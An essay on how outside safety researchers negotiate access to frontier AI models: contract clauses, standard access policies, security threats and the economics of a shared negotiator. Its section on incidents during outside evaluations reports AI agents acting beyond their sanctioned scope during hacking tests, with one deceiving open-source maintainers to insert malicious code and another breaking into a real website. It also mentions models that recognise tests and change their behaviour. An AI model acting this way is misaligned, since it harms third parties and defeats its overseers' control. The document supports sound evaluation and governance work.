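All of this presents access as a way to speed up useful work. Nardo thinks the approach has worked reasonably well for testing before release. It suits the five researchers because a lab benefits from knowing whether its models conceal things, but it is much less suited to a group collecting evidence that a lab is reckless. An agent with both kinds of client would need to make a separate case for the second, probably to policymakers.

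Nardo also warns that a lab's leadership may reassure sympathetic employees that access will come and then not provide it, so an agent should try to move from a friendly conversation to a written agreement fairly quickly.

### The clauses of an access agreement

A lab usually has its own draft contract. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers. Those agreements cover testing before release, and a fine-tuning agreement might differ, but the excerpts are a good guide to the terms a lab is likely to propose first.

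On scope, the lab wants a closed list of users, purposes and tools, partly to keep permission to study a model from turning into free use of it for other work. The outside group wants to be free to follow up a surprising result. The five researchers could accept a cap on training runs in exchange for a broadly worded purpose, such as "research on concealment in language models", so that they wouldn't have to ask permission for every new experiment.

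By default, OpenAI gives testers models intended for the public or ready for release. When an evaluation requires deeper access, such as a helpful-only model with its safeguards removed, OpenAI provides it but demands strict security. Testers in biology and cybersecurity have worked with models both with and without safeguards. Our hypothetical team would gain little from a helpful-only model and should leave it out of its request, since the lab would scrutinize that item most. The team still needs the lab to exempt its account from automatic suspension.

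Researchers want a fixed model, because a result means little if the model changed halfway through the experiment, but labs want to be free to retire old versions. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but it can retire preview models with about two weeks' notice. It retires tuned copies along with their base model. The contract should therefore name a dated version and say how long the lab will keep the tuned copies after publication, so that others can check the work. It should also cover the filters around the model. Harrington and Vermeulen asked labs to keep these stable and documented, since a new filter can change the answers even when the model stays the same. If the lab can't promise any of this, dedicated capacity may be an alternative. According to OpenAI's documentation, some developers may be able to buy it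 after a model's shutdown date.

**Duration.** The lab wants an end date, and the group should ask for the term to start when the access works, because account set-up can easily take the first six weeks of a six-month agreement. Six months suits an experiment, but a group that monitors models over time needs access that continues from one project to the next.

**Confidentiality.** OpenAI treats the outputs of "Non-Public Models" as confidential, along with any work the tester creates by using them. The definition includes versions and snapshots that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the proposed publication date. For someone testing a model before launch, that part of the restriction can end with the launch. But OpenAI would never release the five researchers' fine-tuned copies, so on a literal reading all their results could stay confidential even though anyone can buy the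 base model. Adding a sentence that says a fine-tuned copy of a public model counts as public would fix this. A team signing its first contract could easily miss the problem, but an agent who had seen it once could raise it for every later client.

Another excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. This limits the duty, but two years is a long time in a field where a model may be obsolete within months.

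**Review and redaction.** OpenAI requires testers to submit their work for review and written approval before publication, and says it checks for confidential material and factual accuracy. Labs have good reasons to review papers before publication, because a paper might reveal a trade secret or a working attack. But the excerpt contains no deadline and no list of grounds for refusal. METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular have all published reports after this kind of review, but published reports can't show what a lab removed or which other reports it stopped.

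An outside group would prefer that the lab have the right to comment on research before publication, rather than the right to approve it. The group might settle for a deadline after which the lab's silence counts as consent, redaction only of defined secrets, and permission to say that the lab removed something.

**Freedom to describe the access.** Under OpenAI's excerpts, the terms of the agreement are confidential, but readers of a study need to know some of them. If the five researchers fail to uncover a concealed fact, the meaning of that result depends on whether they had log-probabilities or only the model's answers. The agent also can't add terms to the map or cite them in the next negotiation if the client isn't allowed to share them.

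The team should ask to publish the model version, the type and length of access, any payment and the lab's review rights. It should also ask to show the full agreement to its agent and the agent's other clients. A lab may well resist this, because the next group would start negotiations by asking for every concession the lab had made.

**Withdrawal.** Labs want to be able to stop access immediately. Google grants and removes access and credits in its academic programme at its own discretion. Labs can have good reason to act quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that a misconfigured testing environment had let models reach the public internet during outside evaluations, and announced a review of its own approach. The outside group wants a list of grounds for withdrawal, written notice, time to fix problems and a promise that it won't lose access over unwelcome findings. A fair compromise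 lets the lab suspend access immediately after a security incident but requires it to give reasons within a few days and hear an appeal. The contract should also extend the group's time if a government order takes the model offline, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June.

### A standard access policy

An agreement that names Fable 5.2 does not cover its successor. Anthropic put three versions of Fable on sale between June and November 2026, so a team that needed three months to negotiate each agreement would spend much of its time negotiating. Labs still negotiate the most extensive access case by case. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR got its own arrangement with Anthropic in October. Evaluators have begun to ask for common terms in a set of joint conditions, which *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs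 want full access* (The News International, 2026) describes, but those conditions concern evaluators who work inside a lab.

A standard access policy would set out who can get which kind of access and on what terms, and would apply to each new model by default. An agent is well placed to draft one because it already knows what outside groups need and what lab staff will tolerate. The labs could then adopt or amend the draft. They have acknowledged the gap through the Frontier Model Forum, which lists clear guidelines on the access that each type of assessment needs among the work still to do.

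For the five researchers, a good policy might let any group with relevant published work and adequate security fine-tune any model on general sale and get its log-probabilities, with a decision on each application within a month. They would apply under the policy each time a model came out, without negotiating the terms again. A public policy also makes it visible when a lab withdraws access. If OpenAI had promised researchers the ability to train its models, it could still have closed its fine-tuning service in 2026, but it would have had to offer them an alternative or openly break the promise. The promise would have to describe what researchers can do, because a policy that only named the service would have ended with it.

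A policy risks fixing a weak standard. A lab will want criteria it can defend to everyone it turns away, and "groups trying to make AI go well" is not one of them. Academic affiliation is much easier to check, but it would exclude the five researchers. The drafter may also ask for less than the lab would have given. A policy based on Anthropic's public programmes in 2024 would have offered only credits, and a colleague might have cited it to oppose the exception that an employee arranged for Ryan.

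The policy can avoid some of this by setting its terms as a minimum, allowing better individual agreements and expiring after a year unless the lab renews it. But a written minimum still tends to become the normal offer, and a lab employee can answer a request for activations by saying that the policy provides fine-tuning. An agent would do better to negotiate several individual agreements first and draft the policy from their best terms. It can only do that if its clients are allowed to disclose what they signed, so freedom to describe the access is probably worth more to later groups than a few extra months of access are to the first one.

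## Removing security obstacles

A lab's security team can block an agreement that everyone else at the lab supports. An intermediary body could do some of the security work that small research groups can't do well alone, but it first has to know what the lab is worried about.

### What a lab risks

The weights are the most valuable thing to steal, but researchers can usually work while the weights stay on the lab's servers. A lab can also lose trade secrets in smaller pieces. Charnock and colleagues note that log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and details of its architecture, and that an evaluator who works for several labs may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A rival can also collect a model's answers in bulk and train an imitation on them (distillation).

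*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a RUSI paper, gives examples of these threats. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have distilled its models. That August, Google's security researchers reported that access tokens had been stolen from Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records. The thieves used the tokens to copy large volumes of those companies' data. Research access creates a similar risk, because anyone who steals a researcher's login can do whatever the lab lets that researcher do. An account left open after a project ends is especially risky because its owner no longer monitors it.

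Someone with access to a model can misuse it without stealing it. A dishonest evaluator could ask a helpful-only model for help with a cyberattack, and anyone who learns how a lab's classifiers work can evade them more easily. Tampering requires deeper access, such as the ability to retrain a model or edit its internals. Someone with that access can remove the model's safeguards or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

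Mistakes can do as much damage as malice. In February 2023 Meta sent the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and the complete model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Of the examples in the RUSI paper, this one is closest to research access, but a lab avoids that risk if researchers work through an API instead.

### The RUSI matrix

Hurel and colleagues drew on three online workshops between October and December 2025, and on consultations with individual specialists. They heard from 39 experts in all, including evaluators, security specialists and lab staff. Google supported the project. The paper covers closed models and outside evaluators, but not access for regulators.

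Its centrepiece is a matrix that rates how much each of eight kinds of access helps to carry out each of eight threats. "High" means the access is a primary way to carry out the threat, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps substantially, and "low" means it helps only indirectly.

| Kind of access | High-rated threats |
|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading answers | Bypassing safeguards |
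| Reading the model's internals | Theft of the model; accidental exposure |
| Changing the model's internals, including by fine-tuning | Tampering; bypassing safeguards; use of the model to do harm; access that outlasts its permission |
| Settings, such as the system prompt | None |
| Training data | Reconstruction of the lab's methods; accidental exposure |
| Test data and results | Accidental exposure |
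| Connected tools and software | Access that outlasts its permission |
| The servers that run the model | Stolen credentials; access that outlasts its permission |

Hurel and colleagues rate permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access. Their ratings describe how much each kind of access would help an attacker, not how likely an attack is. They call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Labs disclose few incidents, so expert judgement was probably the best evidence available, but a "high" rating isn't a good enough reason to refuse a request.

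The matrix is also too coarse for some requests, such as the one from the five interpretability researchers who want to fine-tune a model to conceal something. It puts them in the worst row, together with people who can edit a model's safety controls directly. But a team that fine-tunes through an API changes only its own copy, so it can't tamper with the model that other customers use, though it could still train its copy to stop refusing harmful requests. An agent could explain this in the request memo so that the security team can concentrate on misuse.

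The paper also matches the threats with protective measures. It assigns each measure to the lab or to the lab and evaluator jointly, and none to the evaluator alone. The lab is responsible for technical defences, such as sealed computing environments that allow no export, against theft, reconstruction, bypassed safeguards and harmful use. The lab and evaluator share responsibility for training staff, checking who still has access and reporting incidents. An intermediary can probably contribute most to these shared tasks.

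Hurel and colleagues recommend that labs, evaluators and policymakers agree on common names for levels of access, perhaps the AL1 to AL3 scale, and on standards for granting, securing, monitoring and withdrawing access. They also want evaluators to request only the access their work requires, and the matrix to be revised regularly as evidence from real incidents accumulates. The need for such standards is likely to grow. According to RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, participants at an event in May thought evaluators would need deeper access than before, partly because models can now recognise tests and change their behaviour.

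### Incidents during outside evaluations

The RUSI paper focuses on harm that people cause, deliberately or by accident, through access to a model. But in July 2026 evaluators discovered that models under test had themselves attacked real targets. On 4 August OpenAI described two cases involving its models, both of which happened during tests of hacking ability with some safeguards switched off.

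One incident occurred at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had asked AI agents to break into a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, but hadn't told them what else they could do online. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project by deceiving the people who ran it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

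The other incident occurred at the security company Irregular, which had meant to keep its tests offline. A configuration error left the internet connection open, and an OpenAI model broke into a real website that had the same name as the fictional target in one exercise. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Anthropic and Meta had also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests.

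AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff contained it within about an hour. The problem at Irregular went unnoticed for much longer. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs, begun after OpenAI disclosed a separate escape from one of its own test environments. The search found three incidents at Irregular, the earliest from April. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts the search had missed.

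Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that such behaviour is hard to spot because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks the model is supposed to make. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and Irregular typically had 48 to 72 hours to complete its evaluations.

Evaluators who test capable agents therefore have to protect the outside world from the model, and the model from thieves. An ordinary check of passwords, laptops and door locks would not have prevented either case. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is building monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run. It is also adding checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route, because a faulty prompt had led some of them to believe they couldn't.

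Anthropic mistakenly told Claude in its prompt that it had no internet access, which the company attributed to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Irregular now plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers and to check fictional names again before every run. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees with testers on isolation, credentials, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test.

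Much outside research doesn't need these precautions. The five researchers would question a model that has no tools and can't act online. An intermediary working for them should make sure a lab doesn't apply its new rules for hacking tests to every outside group.

### What an intermediary could supply

An intermediary could help in at least seven ways. The cost and savings entries below are reasoned estimates, because outside groups rarely publish what they spend on security.

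| Measure | Threat it mainly reduces | Who bears the cost | Is it cheaper when groups share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit or certificate | Stolen credentials, accidental leaks | The group or its funder | Only slightly, unless the groups work on one system |
| Hired consultancy | Whatever weakness the lab has objected to | The intermediary's funder or the client | Somewhat, because later clients can reuse the advice |
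| Secure premises | Theft or leaks of internals and documents | A funder pays for the rooms, groups for travel | Yes, if enough groups use them |
| Managed accounts | Stolen credentials, accounts left open | The lab runs them; the intermediary keeps the list of users | Yes |
| Named liaison | Misunderstandings, slow reporting of incidents | The intermediary, plus the lab for its own contact | Yes |
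| Separation of duties | Theft, misuse or tampering by an insider | The group, in staff time, or the intermediary | Yes, especially for small groups |
| Privacy-preserving access | Theft of weights, leaks of an evaluator's tests | The lab and philanthropic funders | Yes for the software, less so for each lab's set-up |

An audit examines one organisation's computers, staff and habits, so a certificate for one group is little evidence of another's security. An intermediary could still spare each group repeated audits by persuading several labs to accept the same certificate. There is no agreed standard for such a certificate yet. The European Commission's *Qualification requirements for external evaluators of GPAI models with systemic risk* (2026) shows that in June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still inviting experts to discuss what independence and qualifications outside evaluators should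 have.

In July a commenter on Nardo's essay about the access gap asked whether outside groups should obtain SOC 2, a common report on how a company protects data. Nardo thought it was unclear what kinds of security the labs cared about. An intermediary could ask the labs before anyone paid for an audit. It could also hire a consultancy to fix the specific weakness a lab had objected to in one client's security, then adapt the resulting rules on storing transcripts or closing accounts for the next client.

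Charnock and colleagues note that other industries routinely use document-review rooms, escorts and staff screening to protect sensitive material. If several research groups shared a site, one audit could cover its building and computers. The site would be useful to groups that read activations or internal documents, but a team that only sends prompts through an API would have little reason to travel there.

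**Accounts.** Of these measures, managed accounts probably offer the most benefit for the effort. The five researchers asked for three named users. If one of those users left in the second month, the intermediary could tell the lab the same day, and if everyone forgot, the account would still expire automatically on a set date. Hurel and colleagues also recommend hardware security keys and a checklist for people who leave. Only the lab can close an account on its own systems, so the access agreement should name someone there who will do so on request.

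Charnock and colleagues warn that labs may not have enough experienced staff to run the safeguards that outside access requires, and suggest that each lab appoint a liaison. The intermediary could provide a counterpart to make sure both sides have the same written description of a test. A shared description might have caught the misunderstanding over internet access at Irregular.

Under separation of duties, one person might approve access, another use it and a third check the logs. A team of five can hardly do this, because the person checking the logs would be a close colleague of the person using the model. An intermediary could supply an outside reviewer. But a reviewer who saw several labs' secrets could carry know-how between them, so the intermediary might need a different person for each lab, which would reduce the saving from sharing a reviewer.

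**Privacy-preserving access** uses hardware and cryptography to keep each side's secrets from the other. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model. The evaluators were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI, and the non-profit OpenMined supplied the software. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the test ran in a protected computing environment, so that the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the questions. Google couldn't see the answers either, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

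An ordinary API already hides the weights from users who only send prompts, so this trial mainly benefited the evaluators. If a lab sees their questions, they may later be used to prepare a model for the test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods do particularly little to protect evaluators' privacy.

Labs would gain more if similar technology let outsiders study a model's internals safely. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a system that would give evaluators useful measurements without the raw weights and would limit how much information they could take out. But keeping prompts secret from a lab also prevents it from checking them for misuse, so it may want an intermediary to check them instead.

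No small research group could build such a system. OpenMined spent nearly a decade on its software, with several years of support from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. In a 2024 trial, Anthropic and AISI tested the software only with GPT-2, an old public model, and public data. Other groups can now build on this software, but each lab still has to commit staff, as Google did with its security, legal and engineering teams.

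### Whether to prepare before a lab asks

Most of these measures cost money before any lab has promised access. Nardo was sceptical of early security work because the main obstacle to access kept changing. Early access to Mythos, for example, had gone to operators of critical software, regardless of how secure other applicants were. Nardo also expected good security practice to change within six months, as AI improved both attack and defence.

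The Mythos case is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic was mainly choosing cyber defenders, whom RUSI treats separately from evaluators, and it still set security requirements for them. The case shows that good security isn't enough to get access, but a group may still be refused for poor security.

Nardo had also spoken to senior lab employees, who thought early security work was the best way to narrow the access gap. They should know what their colleagues are likely to object to. But this is a second-hand report from an unknown number of people, and security work is easy for them to recommend because outsiders do most of it and the lab commits to nothing.

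Their advice looks better after July's incidents. Anthropic has promised more rigorous checks on its vendors, and groups that test dangerous abilities can now expect questions about how they contain a model. But a group that prepared in June would probably have spent its money on preventing theft and leaks, and might still have had no good answer about how to contain an agent. This supports Nardo's point that the details are hard to predict.

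Outside groups should probably start using hardware keys now and keep an up-to-date list of who has access. Both precautions are cheap, and almost any lab will want them. Groups can put off getting security certificates and secure premises until a lab asks for them, unless the work would take so long that access would come too late. An intermediary makes waiting less risky because it can keep a consultancy on call and will hear from several labs when their requirements change.

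### One attractive target

An intermediary that held thirty groups' logins to three labs would be a far more attractive target than any one of those groups. The Drift theft shows how much an attacker can reach through a single trusted partner. Even the intermediary's consultancy reports would be worth stealing, since they would describe each client's weaknesses.

A mistake at a shared body can also affect everyone who uses it. The Irregular exercise whose fictional target matched a real website caused incidents for several customers. Semafor reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Irregular then cut off internet access for all the models it tests. If an intermediary suffered a breach, a lab might suspend access for all of the intermediary's clients, including those not at fault.

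A shared body can also spread warnings quickly. Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. If the two labs had used separate testers with the same fault, OpenAI might have had to wait for Anthropic's public report.

An intermediary can reduce the danger by not holding researchers' logins. Labs could issue accounts directly to named researchers and give the intermediary only the power to close them. An attacker who took over the intermediary could then lock researchers out, but couldn't use their access. Shared premises are harder to protect in this way, because sensitive material from several labs would pass through one site. For work that needs a secure room, the intermediary would often do better to arrange visits to the lab's offices, where the lab already has to guard the model.

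## Whether many groups do better with one negotiator

Even if nobody steals its files, a shared negotiator has to pay its staff, and its clients have to spend time explaining what they want. Nardo's July proposal gave two reasons why this might be worthwhile. The staff would learn how each lab works once, on behalf of everyone, and the labs would face one professional negotiator instead of many loosely coordinated organisations. The first reason is about saving time and money, the second is about bargaining power, and either can hold without the other. For example, a negotiator that files thirty unconnected requests might save its clients a lot of time but get them no better terms than they would have got alone.

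### Shared cost

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose each outside group wants access from four labs. For each lab, a group needs 40 hours to learn who decides on access, what the lab has agreed to before, and which clauses it will change. Writing a request and seeing it through takes another 20 hours. A group that negotiates for itself therefore spends 4 × (40 + 20) = 240 hours, and *n* such groups spend 240*n* hours.

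An intermediary body also needs 160 hours to learn about the four labs, but only once. It spends 80 hours on each client's four requests, and each client's staff spend 15 hours briefing it. Fundraising, hiring, accounts and other overheads take 1,800 hours a year, about what one full-time employee works. The total for *n* clients is 1,960 + 95*n* hours, which is less than the 240*n* hours the groups would spend on their own if there are at least fourteen of them. With five clients, the body would take 2,435 hours to do what the groups could have done in 1,200. With thirty, it would take 4,810 hours instead of 7,200.

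An intermediary may struggle to find fourteen clients. In *Model access for third-parties*, Nardo lists about thirty organisations and academic teams that might count as outsiders, from evaluators to grantmakers, but says that giving access to only three to five of them might capture most of the benefit. If that is right, those few should negotiate for themselves, because an intermediary serving only them would at least double the work.

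In the example, each client avoids 160 hours of learning about the labs and spends 15 on briefing, while the requests take as long as before. The time saved therefore depends entirely on how much one person can learn about a lab on another's behalf.

Nardo's own doubt was that outside groups' staff already have social and professional connections with lab employees, so perhaps they should do the negotiating. In those 40 hours, a group gains both information and trust. An agent can pass on the information to anyone, such as the clause in OpenAI's contract that could keep results from a fine-tuned model confidential. But a lab employee who forwards a memo from a former colleague is vouching for that colleague, and won't necessarily do the same for a stranger represented by the same agent. If clients still have to spend half the learning time maintaining their own contacts, the body needs 31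 clients to break even.

A sensible division of labour would have the client make the introduction and the agent handle the memo, the security questions and the contract. An agent could also earn some trust itself, because it expects to return with other clients and so has a reason not to recommend careless ones. But a new organisation has no record of good recommendations, and would have to build one while it has the fewest clients to share its costs.

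Nardo also worried about what else the skilled people this work needs could be doing. Someone who can explain interpretability to a security engineer, read a contract and guess which request a lab will accept could probably do useful research or policy work instead. If an hour of the body's time is worth an hour and a half of its clients' time, the body needs 29 clients. If it is worth two hours, the body needs 61, and above about 2.8 hours no number is enough. The comparison can also favour the body, since researchers who negotiate for themselves give up research too. If the body's hours are worth half as much as theirs, it needs only six clients, which is a reason to hire an experienced contracts manager before a promising researcher.

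Labs may also treat every request as new, as they mostly still do for the deepest access. If the body had to learn each lab afresh for each client, it would spend 255 hours per client, including the briefing, plus its overheads. A client working alone would spend 240, so the body would never save time, however many clients it had. This is an extreme case, because even when a lab reopens every clause, someone who has seen its draft contract before knows which parts are likely to need attention.

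Looking at a single year also overstates the benefit of an intermediary body. Groups that negotiated last year remember much of what they learned, while the body's overheads recur every year. It is hard to say how much of that knowledge stays useful, but some of it went out of date in 2026, when OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to new customers and the criteria for getting Anthropic's strongest model changed within weeks.

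| Change to the example | Clients needed to save time |
|---|---|
| None | 14 |
| The body reuses earlier requests and spends 10 hours on each, not 20 | 11 |
| The body's hours are worth one and a half of its clients' hours | 29 |
| Half of everyone's knowledge of the labs survives from the year before | 29 |
| Clients still spend half the learning time on their own contacts | 31 |
| Each lab publishes a clear policy, so learning about it takes 10 hours | 74 |
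| The body has to learn each lab afresh for each client | No number is enough |

A shared negotiator would save the most time with labs whose rules are hard to find but fairly stable. If it persuaded the labs to publish clear access policies, that would help its clients greatly but also remove most of their reason to share a negotiator.

Comparing total hours leaves out the requests that nobody would make without an intermediary. An independent researcher with no contacts won't spend 240 hours on a negotiation, and will use a public model or drop the project instead. If an intermediary gets them access for 95 hours of work, total hours go up even though the intermediary has done its job. A group that already knows all four labs adds 15 hours of briefing and saves no time. The intermediary still needs such groups because they know what the labs have conceded in the past, so it would have to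 offer them better terms than they can get alone.

### Bargaining power

The terms a group can get from a lab depend on how much the lab would lose without that group. Let *V* be the value to a lab of the work that outside groups do with its models, such as finding faults before release. Suppose that the parties to each agreement split the value it adds equally. The groups receive their half as better terms, such as deeper access or more freedom to publish.

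Suppose *V* is 10 with one group, 16 with two and 18 with three. If the groups bargain separately, the lab can count on the other two when it bargains with each one. It has 16 without that group and 18 with it, so they split the difference of 2 evenly and the group gets 1. The same applies to each group, so together they get 3 and the lab keeps 15. If one negotiator can walk away on behalf of all three, the lab has 18 with a deal and nothing without one, so the groups get 9, or 3 each.

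Now let *V* be 4, 9 and 18 for one, two and three groups. Each group that bargains alone adds 9 to what the lab gets from the other two and receives half of that, 4.5, so the three receive 13.5 in total. A joint negotiator still gets them only 9, which is a third less.

The groups whose combined value rises from 10 to 16 to 18 are substitutes, because the lab can manage with only some of them and each adds less than the one before. Those whose combined value rises from 4 to 9 to 18 are complements, which are worth more together than apart. Substitutes gain from negotiating jointly, while complements lose. *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation* (Horn and Wolinsky, 1988) derives this result for a firm that bargains with two groups of workers, who form one union if they are substitutes and two if they are complements. *The Role of Firm Size in Bilateral Bargaining* (Chipty and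 Snyder, 1999) reaches a matching rule for a supplier and any number of buyers. A merger strengthens the buyers if each further buyer adds less to the supplier's surplus (a concave surplus) and weakens them if each adds more (a convex one).

This calculation assumes that each group bargains as if the other deals will stay settled, but a lab that loses one evaluator may have to offer the others more. *Do Buyer-Size Discounts Depend on the Curvature of the Surplus Function?* (Normann, Ruffle and Snyder, 2003) describes models in which one breakdown sets off renegotiation with everyone else. A group's share then depends partly on what it would add as the first or second to sign, not only as the last. For the substitutes above, the share is (1 × 10 + 2 × 6 + 3 × 2) / 12, or about 2.3. The rule still applies in the same direction, but the choice between joint and separate negotiation makes less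 difference.

| Value of one, two and three groups | Separate bargains, other deals stand | Separate bargains, other deals reopen | One joint bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 16, 18 (substitutes) | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| 6, 12, 18 (independent) | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 4, 9, 18 (complements) | 13.5 | 10.25 | 9 |

The example also assumes an equal split, but a professional may be better at bargaining than three researchers are. For complements, though, the professional would have to win more than three-quarters of the 18 to do better than separate talks in which the other deals stand. The example also has only one lab, and a group that can take the same project to a competitor has less need of allies.

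Complements can run into a different problem when they bargain separately. Suppose a lab has to spend 12 on a secure fine-tuning interface before anyone can use it, and each of three groups would then do work worth 8. The total gain is 24 − 12 = 12. Each group assumes the other two have signed, treats the interface as already paid for, and asks for 4, half the value of its work. Together they would take 12, leaving the lab with only enough to cover the interface and no reason to build it. A joint negotiator would ask for 6, half the total gain, and leave the lab with the other 6. The groups would claim less by joining, but the lab may then build the interface.

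Normann and colleagues tested the theory on 72 people, who traded a fictitious good for real money. Each market had one seller, two small buyers who wanted one unit each, and a large buyer who wanted two. When each additional unit cost the seller more to make, which gives a concave surplus, large buyers bid 12 per cent less per unit than small ones. Yet sellers rejected only 10 per cent of the large buyers' bids, against 40 per cent of the small buyers'. When the cost per unit was constant or falling, large and small buyers bid almost the same. The experimenters reshuffled the participants every round so that they could not build reputations, whereas research groups deal with the same few labs for years.

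Evidence from real markets is more mixed. Chipty and Snyder estimated from advertising revenue that the surplus in American cable television was convex, and concluded that cable operators merged to become more efficient, not to bargain harder. *Size Effects and Bargaining Power in the Multichannel Television Industry* (Doudchenko and Yurukoglu, 2016) estimated that large distributors such as Comcast paid about 25 per cent less for content than small ones. The two results are compatible if size helps in ways that the curvature of the surplus doesn't capture. But Comcast's discount may not carry over to thirty research institutes with a shared agent, because they are not a single company that can walk away from a deal, as Comcast can by dropping a channel.

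### Whether outside groups are substitutes

Outside evaluators can probably be either substitutes or complements, depending on what the lab wants from them. If it wants a check on its own results, they are substitutes, because one respected evaluator can provide most of that and a fourth adds little. If it wants expertise it lacks, a team that tests whether a model helps with biological weapons can't replace one that tests whether it helps with cyberattacks. The two teams become complements when the lab needs both to make a believable claim about overall safety.

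Labs' choices in the autumn of 2026 fit this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators and says the company was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. OpenAI's four assessors include Apollo Research, METR and the interpretability company Goodfire, according to Mowshowitz. These are mostly different kinds of organisation, which suggests that each lab was assembling a mix of evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum wants labs to go further by embedding several evaluators across the main areas of risk and letting them report where they disagree. If labs agreed, specialists in different fields would have more reason to bargain separately, and a second opinion in the same field would be more valuable than it is now.

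Whether the groups are substitutes or complements depends on the work they create for the lab as well as the benefits they bring it. If only two employees can supervise outsiders, each additional group is a greater burden than the last, which makes the groups substitutes. They are complements if most of the work is in building the interface, because later groups then add little.

A body with thirty varied clients therefore shouldn't bargain for all of them as a bloc. The five interpretability researchers from the earlier example would gain from joining with similar teams, since a lab that can't agree with them can easily find another small team that fine-tunes models to conceal things. The only institute able to run a certain biology test would do better bargaining alone, though it could still use the body's knowledge of contracts if the body kept the institute's request separate from the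 others.

Substitutes also have to stay together, and the lab has a reason to split them. In the example with values of 10, 16 and 18, each member of the coalition gets 3. The lab could offer one of them 3.5 to sign early. The other two would then add 18 − 10 = 8 between them and get 4, down from 6. The lab would keep 10.5, more than the 9 it gets when the coalition is united. Horn and Wolinsky also considered how a firm might intervene in its workers' choice of union. A lab that chooses its own evaluators is well placed to intervene in a similar way, and may split a coalition unintentionally by inviting the group it knows best.

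An agent that only advises its clients can't prevent this. To gain bargaining power, the clients would have to promise to turn down separate offers, and a small institute with payroll to meet might find that promise hard to keep.

### What happens if the groups refuse

The figures above hold only if the lab gets nothing when the groups walk away. A library consortium can cost a publisher money by cancelling its subscriptions, but an institute that stops asking for model access mostly saves the lab some trouble. The lab may also still benefit from the institute's work. If the groups would carry on with public models and publish results worth 12 of the 18, only 6 is left to bargain over, and a joint negotiator wins 3.

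A threat is credible only if the group would want to carry it out after the lab said no. Most of these groups exist to make AI safer, and an evaluator that refuses to test a dangerous model gives up the work it was founded to do. In a comment on *Model access for third-parties*, a researcher at METR, the best-known evaluator, wrote that METR is not very adversarial with labs from day to day and could get some things it doesn't ask for.

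Evaluators gained some leverage in the autumn. Anthropic committed in September to stronger outside assessment, and it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A lab that has made such a public promise needs someone to help keep it, but it doesn't need any particular group. Anthropic's list includes Accenture, so the candidates aren't all small non-profits with a common outlook. A joint refusal by evaluators might even backfire in Europe, because the Code of Practice exempts labs that can't find a suitable evaluator.

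The AI Evaluator Forum's letter contains no threat to refuse work from labs that reject its conditions. More than 100 people signed it, all in a personal capacity, so it doesn't bind their employers. It may still embarrass labs that fall short of the public standard it sets, but a negotiator couldn't use it to refuse a deal on anyone's behalf.

Labs can withhold things too, and more easily. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a fictional evaluator who fears he won't be invited back unless his report is glowing. A joint negotiator might help, because a lab would find it harder to drop thirty groups than one. But this works only if the other twenty-nine are willing to risk their own access for the one in trouble.

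### Trading research for access

Outside groups usually give labs their safety techniques and benchmarks for free because they want the labs to use them. Since the labs want them too, Nardo considered asking for something in return. In the extreme version, which Nardo thought "pretty terrible", groups would keep developing things that labs want but hold them in secret, then trade them for model access once AI was accelerating research.

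Withholding a technique to trade it for better access looks unpromising even under generous assumptions. If a group values a lab's use of its technique at 10 and better access at 5, giving the technique away is worth 10. Withholding it is worth 15 if the lab agrees to trade and nothing if it doesn't, so the group needs a better than two-in-three chance of agreement, before counting any harm from the delay. The group is also likely to overestimate that chance, because people tend to think well of their own inventions. The lab can't judge the technique without seeing it, and once it has seen it, it may not need to trade. A strong track record helps with this problem, but the new and small groups that most need an intermediary don't have a track record.

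Secrecy also harms others. *On closed-door AI safety research* warns that when labs keep safety research to themselves, effort is duplicated and competitors build stronger models without the safety techniques. Outside groups that withhold their research would do the same harm, with less excuse, since publishing is much of what distinguishes them from the labs.

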